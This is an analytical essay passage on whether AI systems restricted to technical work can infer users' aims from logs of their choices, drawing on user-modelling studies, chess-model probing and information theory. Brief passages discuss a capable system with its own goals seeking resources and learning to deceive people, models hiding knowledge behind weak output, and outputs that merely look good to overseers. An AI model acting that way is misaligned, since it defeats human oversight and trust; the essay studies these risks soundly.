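Zhao and colleagues recorded nine people's screens for at least four days, then had them rate statements from the new method and from GUM, collecting 174 ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave the new statements 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for GUM's. The new statements scored lower on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72, which the researchers had expected because these statements go further beyond what people did. The difference in accuracy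 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with so few ratings this is weak evidence that the new statements are just as accurate.

Many of the inferred motives concern how people work rather than what they ultimately want. One participant apparently turned to productivity tools only after tasks had piled up. Another checked Instagram likes, programming rankings and other people's salaries, and the system inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew about the habits but hadn't connected them. The motive could be part of something he ultimately wants, such as being admired, or just a worry he would be glad to lose.

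The system mistakenly treated one man's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not think this was bad. The system had correctly identified the conflict but wrongly inferred which he would put first. Another participant objected that some of the system's statements applied to her only during spring break, when the recording took place.

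In a second study, with 12 other participants, an AI agent used the inferred motives to suggest ways to help with their work. When one participant was writing a report on social media, an ordinary agent offered an outline, while the agent with the inferred motives offered to divide the work into small pieces with breaks, because the system had inferred that she switched between apps when she felt unsure. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the suggestions based on motives 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the ordinary agent's. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is some evidence that the motives were worth knowing, although participants were mostly rating proposals rather than results. They also rated the system's statements, but correcting them wasn't the study's focus.

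*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system for inferring people's life goals from screenshots. Tempo arranges the screenshots into four levels that resemble the answers to a series of "why?" questions. Single operations, such as a click or a search, form actions, actions form longer activities, and activities serve "personal strivings", the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that people keep returning to over a long time.

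Sapkota and colleagues argue that these strivings can't always be inferred from the record alone, even with more data and better models. For example, someone who compares house prices and schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer belong. Tempo therefore lets people rewrite a goal, move an activity to a different goal, merge goals or remove them, and it treats these corrections as fixed.

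Sapkota found one such mistake in his own results. Tempo had classified messages about ethics approval and coordinating a paper as part of an effort to build professional visibility, when he was only doing the paperwork. After he removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of his goals.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week, with a median of 1,498 screenshots per person. Beforehand, they answered twelve questions about their lives. Six of these asked what mattered most to them, or concerned them most, in areas such as work, relationships and health. The answers to these six come very close to a list of goals, though participants weren't asked for one, so the comparison with versions that didn't receive the answers is especially useful. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

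| What the system used | Each goal is accurate | Each goal matters to me | The set reflects what matters, not just what I happen to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots only | 1.37 | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Screenshots arranged in levels | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Levels and the person's answers | 1.25 | 1.46 | 0.57 |

Participants rated about four in five goals positively for accuracy, whichever version produced them. Arranging the record in levels improved their ratings of the goals as a set, while the answers made individual goals match their priorities better. Sapkota and colleagues found both effects statistically significant, but the size of the first is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The answers also led to some confident mistakes. For example, one participant had to point out that they were not "pivoting to a career as a software engineer".

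All the participants then edited two sets of goals in the laboratory, one showing the intermediate levels and the other showing only the screenshots behind each goal. With the levels, 93% could understand why the system had inferred the goals, compared with 43% with the screenshots, though the two sets contained different goals, which may explain part of the gap. Even when looking at their own screens, people struggled to connect what they had done with the goals the system had inferred. Sapkota and colleagues logged the participants' edits but report how people felt about editing, not how many changes they made, so it is still unclear how much correction Tempo needs.

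### When agreement comes from suggestion

In the studies of GUM, behaviour latticing and Tempo, participants judged whether the systems' descriptions of them were accurate. They know their own aims better than anyone else does, but they read the system's answer before giving their own. People often accept vague descriptions of personality, such as those based on zodiac signs, as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues raise this problem because several of their participants accepted goals they found validating without checking the evidence. One participant in the GUM email study said that people should use GUM instead of zodiac signs.

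The choice of participants makes this harder to rule out. Eleven of Tempo's fourteen participants were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. A goal about becoming an established scholar would probably have suited most of them, even if it had been inferred from someone else's screen.

People might also sincerely agree with an inferred goal that they didn't have before they read it. If people partly construct their preferences when asked, a well-written goal could become theirs as they read it. One Tempo participant could tell that a goal was wrong but not what the right one was, and wanted the system to offer a few alternatives. Choosing one would itself mean adopting an AI output, and the choice might reflect the alternatives offered more than the aims the person already had.

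People can also behave differently when they are watched, which changes the record. During Tempo's week, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. The system may have learned how these people wanted to appear. That is still information about their aims, since someone who hides distractions presumably wants to seem focused, but it is easily mistaken for a description of how they normally live.

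Suggestion can't explain all the results, because participants rejected a fair number of statements and found many of GUM's statements accurate but shallow. Suggestion should raise the ratings of every version of a system, so differences between versions are more reliable evidence than the ratings themselves, at least when people don't know which version they are reading. Tempo's comparison of the three versions was blind.

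Researchers could test inferred goals better by mixing in some inferred for other participants and seeing whether people reject them, or by asking people to write down their own goals before showing them any. In interviews, Sapkota and colleagues asked participants whether they would have written the same goals a week earlier, but that is hard to answer after reading a persuasive list. Testing predictions avoids this problem. Lyu and colleagues could compare an agent's actions with what users had really done, so flattering users couldn't improve the agent's results. A similar test for life goals would take longer, because researchers would have to wait for a choice that people with different goals would make differently.

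### Records that contain only technical work

None of these experiments tested an adoption log by itself. The systems received whole screens, inboxes or months of phone use, and they relied on language models that already contained a great deal of information about people. For example, Tempo inferred that Sapkota wanted to preserve ties with his family and culture while living abroad. Its evidence included classical music videos, food orders, election news and a search for a service to monitor his family's health. A system given only equations, loads and code would have had none of this evidence.

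The email study is the closest of these experiments to a test with restricted input. GUM had only 200 messages from each person, yet three-quarters of its statements were right. But emails are a poor substitute for patches, since people write them to other people, often about their plans. The study is more useful as a record of GUM's mistakes. GUM sometimes made too much of one part of a person's life, such as finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. It also took a phishing email as evidence of one participant's interests.

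Tempo made a similar mistake with a wider record. The goals it inferred were skewed towards work, because relationships, health and other things participants considered central mostly happened away from the computer. An observer who had only Ana's patches would have even less to go on, and might conclude that what matters most to her is motors running on time.

One of Tempo's participants was developing a computer game, so his case is the closest to the drone team's. From the screenshots alone, the system inferred that he was refining how impacts feel in the game. When the record was arranged in levels, it inferred that he was building AI systems for interactive stories. It inferred that he wanted a professional identity beyond his degree only when it also had his answers about his life. These three inferences are roughly a task criterion, a plan and something closer to an ultimate end. A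 single case proves little, but this one fits the view that technical work can reveal a project more easily than the reason for it.

Researchers could test this by taking recordings like Tempo's, deleting everything except the technical outputs and the person's decisions about them, and having a system list the person's aims. Each participant would then try to pick their own list out of four, the other three being those of colleagues on similar projects. If participants succeeded only a quarter of the time, the system would have learned nothing recognisable about them as individuals. The researchers could repeat the test with the messages and web pages restored to see how much those had contributed.

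If Ana does all her work on one computer, every choice in her adoption log also appears on her screen, so an ideal observer who saw only the log for a week could infer no more than one who saw her screen for the same week. But a company may keep its log for years, and Tempo's participants were recorded for only a week. Over several years, Ana might finish the rescue drone, change employers and turn down a border contract, and the log could include choices that no single week of screenshots would show.

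## Whether a restricted domain keeps the inference shallow

An AI system that learns from Ana's log is not an ideal observer. If its developers have confined it to equations, loads and code, it has never read about mountains, climbers or borders, and it may miss things that a better-informed reader would find in the same log. A supporter of domain restriction could combine this ignorance with the limits of the log itself and argue as follows:

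1. The system sees only technical tasks and their results.
2. A person's ends affect her choices only through her task criteria, so her choices reveal no more about her ends than her criteria do.
3. Most technical criteria serve many different ends.
4. A system without concepts of people can't turn regularities in her choices into beliefs about human ends.

If these premises are all true, the system can learn that Ana likes light frames and short functions, but almost nothing about why. The premises about tasks and criteria limit what anybody could learn from the log, while the premise about concepts limits only what the system could learn.

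### What a technical task gives away

The tasks people set depend on what they want. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about their makers, and Kumar and Garrabrant add in *Thoughts on Human Models* that this is especially true of puzzles that stand for more obviously human problems. Suppose a user asks for the shortest routes that take twelve vehicles to 340 stops and then to the same place by 8.45. The request mentions no people, but the vehicles are probably school buses.

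Information theory can separate what the tasks reveal from what the choices add. The mutual information between two things, written I(E; T), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If E is a person's ends, T her tasks and X her choices, then

I(E; T, X) = I(E; T) + I(E; X | T)

The last term is what the choices reveal to an observer who already knows the tasks. In the drone calculation, the team's choice of three light parts made a factory sensor very unlikely. But an observer who knew that the team had asked for a proof that a craft returns to level would have ruled out the sensor before the team chose anything.

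People also hand over material that they have already shaped, and its condition can reveal a lot about what they want. In the main example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot has to cross a room to a door, and nobody has told it to avoid the vase in the middle. The vase is intact, although a person called Alice has been moving about the room. The paper's algorithm calculates how likely the room would be to end up in its present state under different preferences Alice might have, and infers that she wants the vase intact. If she didn't care about vases and had a one-in-two chance of knocking it over on each trip, it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of surviving six trips.

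An existing codebase is like the room. If none of its 200 functions is longer than 30 lines, somebody probably kept them short on purpose. If one function switches on a loudspeaker whenever the camera detects body heat, a reader can also infer something about the plan.

The algorithm has to know in advance how the room works, which Shah and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption. It is less unrealistic for code, since a system expert in software knows a lot about how software behaves. But the algorithm also relies on a model of how people act, which a restricted system is supposed to lack. Even with both kinds of knowledge, it can confuse a means with an end. In another test, a battery-powered toy train is still running and one of the two spare batteries is gone. The algorithm infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries, because the two preferences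 are nearly indistinguishable. In a third test, it learns nothing about a vase that Alice would never have passed.

Developers could remove many of these traces by deleting comments, renaming variables and stating each problem in a standard form. Kumar and Garrabrant think people or systems without human models would have to do this work. It wouldn't hide which problems people bring, however, so "technical" inputs can contain much less information about people than emails do, but they would still contain some.

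### From ends to criteria to choices

The premise that ends work only through criteria lets the supporter of restriction use a theorem. Suppose Ana's ends E shape her criteria C, her criteria shape her choices X, and her ends have no other influence on her choices. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

I(E; X) ≤ I(E; C)

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states that computation on data can't increase the data's mutual information with anything else. For example, a photocopy of a letter can't contain more information about the letter's author than the letter does.

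The proof counts what C and X together reveal about E in two ways:

I(E; C) + I(E; X | C) = I(E; X) + I(E; C | X)

The second term on the left is zero, because once an observer knows Ana's criteria, her choices add no information about her ends. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(E; X) can't be larger than I(E; C).

For example, suppose a team is equally likely to work for a farm or a rescue service. A quarter of farm teams and three-quarters of rescue teams care most about weight, and the rest care most about cost. Knowing a team's criterion would give an observer 0.19 bits of information about whom it works for. Seeing one choice would give only 0.12 bits if teams that care most about weight take the lightest frame 90% of the time and the others take it 10% of the time. A thousand choices would reveal the criterion almost with certainty and bring the total close to 0.19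 bits, but no number of choices could raise it above that.

Ends can also affect choices without changing what we would naturally call the criteria. A farm team and a rescue team may both want low weight, but the rescue team may pay €4 to save a gram while the farm team will pay only €1. Ana may spend ten seconds on a battery tray and an hour on a heat camera.

A defender can reply that the price and the hour reflect further criteria. If "criteria" covers every trade-off, exception and hesitation, the premise is true almost by definition. But criteria in this broad sense may reveal a great deal about ends, and the inequality then allows the choices to reveal a great deal too. For a mathematician who wants beautiful proofs for their own sake, the criterion is the end, so the inequality doesn't limit what the choices can reveal about it.

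The theorem is more useful to developers who build the bottleneck themselves. Suppose they train the system only on the weight of each adopted frame and discard everything else about the decision. However capable the system is, and however the team reached its decision, the system can't learn more about the team's aims from this feedback than those weights contain. This guarantee depends on how the developers handle the data, which they can check.

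### Common criteria in uncommon combinations

The limit on choices is only partly reassuring, because several technical criteria together can reveal far more about people's ends than one can. A single criterion usually reveals little, since so many people share it.

Suppose farm teams split evenly between surveying large fields and spraying small ones, and rescue teams split evenly between searching near their base and carrying supplies to distant valleys.

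| | Light payload | Heavy payload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short range | Rescue (searching) | Farm (spraying) |
| Long range | Farm (surveying) | Rescue (supplies) |

Half of the farm teams and half of the rescue teams want a long range, so learning that a team wants one gives an observer zero bits about whom it works for. Learning that it wants a heavy payload also gives zero bits. But a team that wants both works for a rescue service, so learning both gives the one bit needed to identify whom it works for.

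Real criteria rarely balance this neatly, though milder cases are probably common. Ten yes-or-no criteria can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 purposes, even if half of all purposes share each criterion. In the data processing inequality, C stands for all of a person's criteria together, so the limit it sets need not be low even if revealing criteria are rare.

The combination of criteria a person uses helps an observer infer their aims only if people with different aims combine criteria differently. Nearly everyone wants valid proofs, fast code and light frames, so knowing that someone wants all three reveals little about their aims.

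So the premise is right about most single criteria, but a log of several hundred varied choices may well reveal the plan behind them. It is less likely to reveal ultimate ends, because people with the same plan but different reasons for it may want the same outputs.

### Information that a system can't use

Data can contain information that an observer cannot extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power would decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone without the key.

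Xu and colleagues measure what a particular observer can extract. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Then

usable information = H_V(E) − H_V(E | X)

H_V(E) is the average uncertainty about E, in bits, left by the best method in V that ignores the data X. H_V(E | X) is the uncertainty left by the best method in V that uses X. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

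In the farm and rescue example, range and payload together contain one bit about the customer. An observer who can look at either criterion but can't combine them can use none of it. If a program reports whether the two "match", meaning long range with heavy payload or short range with light payload, the same observer gains the whole bit from the report.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information in this way, violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that the inequality survives, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Both are right, because they are talking about different quantities. The range and payload already determine everything the observer can learn from the program, but some of it is still new to this observer.

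The premise about concepts is therefore a claim about V, namely that a restricted system lacks the methods that would connect a log to human ends. This is plausible because those methods seem to require a lot of knowledge about people. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple and explicit way to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. They call this failure indicative but not a proof. A system that has never encountered any of this work seems unlikely to find an answer while designing frames.

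This protection lasts only as long as the system can't interpret the logs. Its successor, or a general AI system that somebody asks to read them, may be able to infer a lot from them. Developers who keep detailed logs because their current system can't interpret them are taking the same risk as someone who trusts a cipher that others may later break.

A system can also use information about people without interpreting it as we would. From enough logs, it might learn that users who ask for long range and heavy payload usually ask next for a waterproof box and a loudspeaker. It wouldn't know that the box holds bandages or what a climber is. In one sense it would have no beliefs about human ends, but it would have found a pattern that human ends produce, which it could use to predict what these users will accept.

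### Whether predicting choices requires a chooser

Chess is a way to test whether a system confined to a narrow domain will come to represent people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games from Lichess, a chess website. The models began with no knowledge of chess, and the game records contained no information about the players.

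Karvonen then tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal numbers, partway through a game, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The classifier was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 69.3% for an untrained network of the same design. Some of its accuracy therefore came from the moves themselves, but training added about 21 percentage points.

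The model also used its estimate of player skill to choose moves. Karvonen calculated how its internal values differed between games by strong and weak players, then shifted them towards those for strong players. On boards scrambled by 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model had apparently inferred from the strange positions that the players were weak, and so played weakly.

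Nobody taught the model that players exist, but it learned to estimate their skill because strong and weak players make different moves, so the estimate improved its predictions. This is good evidence that a system can represent something about people without ready-made concepts of them. It is much weaker evidence that a system would represent people's aims, because skill is a trait rather than an aim, Karvonen looked for it deliberately, and the estimate may only be a number that rises when the moves are good.

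Estimating skill also helped the model because its task was to predict people, which many technical systems don't do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out that superhuman chess engines don't necessarily predict human decisions. Maia-2, the model they study, is designed to predict them and takes the players' ratings as an input. Similarly, a system has little need to represent mathematicians if it only searches for valid proofs, but more if it learns to predict which valid proof they will adopt.

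*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports a similar contrast for systems that learn by trial and error. They pick up human preferences when their environment contains real or simulated humans, but not otherwise.

Suppose Ana and Chidi use the same system equally often. When choosing between two patches, Ana takes the one with shorter functions 90% of the time and Chidi takes it 10% of the time. If the system can't tell them apart, both patches are equally likely to be chosen, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each choice. If it can infer from earlier choices which of them is using it, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits. Training that rewards accurate prediction will therefore favour a system that distinguishes the two users, even if it has no names for them.

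Whether training would also favour a representation of their ends depends on the tasks. If the system already represents Ana's criteria for frames accurately, and her ends affect her choices only through those criteria, then representing her ends as well wouldn't improve its predictions about frames. It would help when she brings a new kind of task, because the system would have to infer her criteria for it. Training is therefore more likely to favour representing people's ends in a system that serves many kinds of project than in one that designs only frames.

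A system can therefore predict choices fairly well without representing anyone's ultimate goals, but it probably can't do so without representing something about the people choosing, and even that limited representation is a human model.

### What the task and the feedback bring in

In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed how much an AI system has to model people. Shah proposed rating human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's rating depends mainly on its task, so a system that does physics needs to model people much less than one that does sales or marketing, whatever the training method.

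Garrabrant replied that people also oversee how a system works, and that this oversight brings in much of "the richness of being human" even when the task doesn't. Shah came to agree. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, as when a checker tests a proof or a load tests a frame. But there seems to be no human-independent standard for good reasoning, so people who give feedback on the process have to rely on their own standards. Shah guessed that feedback on process might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add perhaps 1% in a marketing system, and said the ten was made up.

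When the drone team approves a patch that fixes a measured delay, the approval is close to feedback on results. "Look at the sensor first" and "don't rewrite the module to fix one line" are feedback on process, and they show how Ana thinks about her work.

Rewarding only results creates a different danger, because the system has to find its own ways of reasoning, perhaps through a long, evolution-like search, and its methods may be alien and hard to inspect. Garrabrant thought this danger differed in kind from the risk posed by human models and wanted researchers to study both. Shah still thought that systems trained with human oversight were much more likely to succeed, although he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from marketing.

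Shah also expected restriction to protect people less as systems became more capable. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat more intelligent than humans couldn't deceive people if it knew almost nothing about them. But if a vastly more capable system had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, start investigating the outside world, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant didn't want anyone to rely on restricted systems forever either. A system may have no concepts of people when it is released, but if it can investigate, nothing guarantees that it won't form them later.

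### How many bits a useful system needs

Shah had raised a more general objection in an earlier reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want very few of them. Information about what people want narrows the possibilities, so the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most of it. Such a system understands people very well, even if nobody built a human model into it. Restricting the information therefore also limits how useful the system can be.

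Suppose there are a million ways to build the drone's frame. Picking one takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000). The load and size limits might cut the million to a thousand, which supplies about 10 bits. If the system then offers a menu of four, the team supplies two more by choosing. The remaining eight or so bits have to come from elsewhere, such as a longer specification or what the system has learned about engineers' preferences.

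The argument is persuasive about usefulness but doesn't show that the system must learn people's ultimate ends. All eight bits could concern bolts, costs and ease of repair, and a farm and a border agency might supply the same ones. The level of concern also depends on whether a user supplies the bits in a request that the system doesn't retain or training builds them in permanently. A few permanent bits about what inspectors overlook are more worrying than many bits about bolts in a single request.

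The objection is stronger for broad tasks than for narrow ones. In conversation with Garrabrant, Shah mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that an AI system can do some science without modelling people. Such a system only has to predict shapes accurately, so nobody has to tell it what makes a shape desirable. But a designer told only to "design a good city" would have to find out nearly everything they need to know about the people who will live there.

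### Whether technology is free of people

Supporters of restriction sometimes write as if mathematics, physics and technology were all outside the human world. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that developers train AI only on inputs that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like creatures had built the AI. A theorem about prime numbers would pass this strict test.

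A critic answered that most engineering problems would fail the test and that only a few very narrow ones could pass. To design a faster computer chip, a system needs to know how present-day factories work, what tools are for sale, how existing compilers behave, and what customers count as a working chip. None of this would be the same for the octopuses, whose chemical and clothing industries would look quite different from ours. The defence was that a looser restriction might still help, and that researchers should measure how much a confined system can do.

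Defenders of technical AI also compare it with a chess program, but most engineering lacks the complete rules that let a chess program play superbly without considering anything beyond the board. How good a rocket design is depends on what happens when somebody builds the rocket, and the value of research depends partly on what other people do with it. A system could perhaps judge designs in a simulation with its own fixed standards, but somebody would have to decide what the simulation includes.

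"Technical domain" therefore covers tasks that require very different amounts of information about people. Searching for formal proofs of given statements requires almost none. Designing a frame to a full specification requires a little more, and deciding which drone would sell requires a great deal. A developer's promise that a system knows "only technology" means very little unless the developer also says which of these tasks the system does.

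### Never taught and never asked

The restricted system discussed so far never learned about people. A company could more easily take a general language model, which has learned from much of the internet, and give it only technical queries. The two systems might produce identical frames, but limiting the general model's queries would not remove what it knows about people.

The chess study by Jiao and colleagues shows that weak or narrow behaviour may reveal little about what a model has learned. They chose positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low skill level for the players but picks the best move when given a high one. The model's weights are the same in both cases. Jiao and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the model's internal activity as it processed each position. The classifiers were right about 96%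 of the time on average, whatever the stated skill level.

They next retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move and makes up 8.2% of the model. In the lowest skill range, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model therefore already contained the knowledge needed for good play when it was blundering. They selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at high skill, so the result doesn't show that such knowledge is present whenever a model gives a weak answer. It also concerns chess concepts, not concepts of people. But it is a clear reason not to assume that a model lacks knowledge of a subject just because that knowledge doesn't appear in its output.

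The premise about concepts is false for a general model. It can recognise a heat camera, list the organisations that buy one and estimate how often each would also want a long-range radio. Somebody had to supply the list of purposes and the probabilities in the drone calculation, but a general model could produce both itself. It could also guess, before anyone had chosen a part, that a drone is probably for filming weddings.

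Even a model that knows a lot about people would still be limited by the data. If farm, rescue and border teams are equally likely to choose light parts, the model can't use that choice to tell them apart. Restricting queries therefore still gives some protection, but only because of the information missing from the log.

Building a system that was never taught about people is hard, because even mathematics textbooks contain trains, apples and interest rates. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that training in computer-generated virtual environments is much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. A system kept from learning about people would have to learn without most of what they have written, including most of their advice on solving problems.

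### Closing the channels

Developers can limit the information that any kind of system receives from users' choices. They can accept only coarse feedback, prevent the system from keeping information from one task to the next, or compare finished versions themselves so that all selection happens outside the system.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
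| Coarse feedback, such as accept or reject | Edits, comments and guidance on process | At most one bit per decision on average, plus whatever the tasks reveal | The system learns criteria slowly and people guide its reasoning less |
| No memory across tasks | Patterns that appear only across one person's tasks | What each task and choice reveals alone | Users restate their preferences and correct the same mistakes again |
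| Selection outside the system | Training on individual choices | The developers' choices between versions | Improvement is slow and the system can't adapt to each user |

Coarse feedback removes information about criteria and ends together. Developers who know which criteria matter can do better by recording only those, as in the example of training only on weights, but they will miss any criterion that nobody thought to record.

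Removing a system's memory between tasks works best against inferences from distinctive combinations of choices. If a team chooses a long-range radio in one task and a strong frame in another, a system that can't connect the tasks can't tell from either choice whether the customer is a farm or a rescue service. But the developers also have to avoid linking the team's choices during training. Shuffling the records of many users and removing their names would help, unless the tasks themselves identify the team.

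Selection outside the system can convey very little information. If developers compare ten versions in each of twelve rounds and keep one each time, their choices convey at most 12 × log₂ 10, or about 40 bits. A thousand choices from menus of four can convey up to 2,000 bits. Some of the developers' choices may still favour versions whose outputs merely look good, which is the outer-loop problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

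These measures can be combined, and each makes the system more like a catalogue that its users have to search for themselves. That may be acceptable for proof search, where a checker does most of the evaluation and a team can read three proofs in an afternoon. It would be a poor way to design a transit system, where people would discover most of their requirements only after seeing the first few designs.
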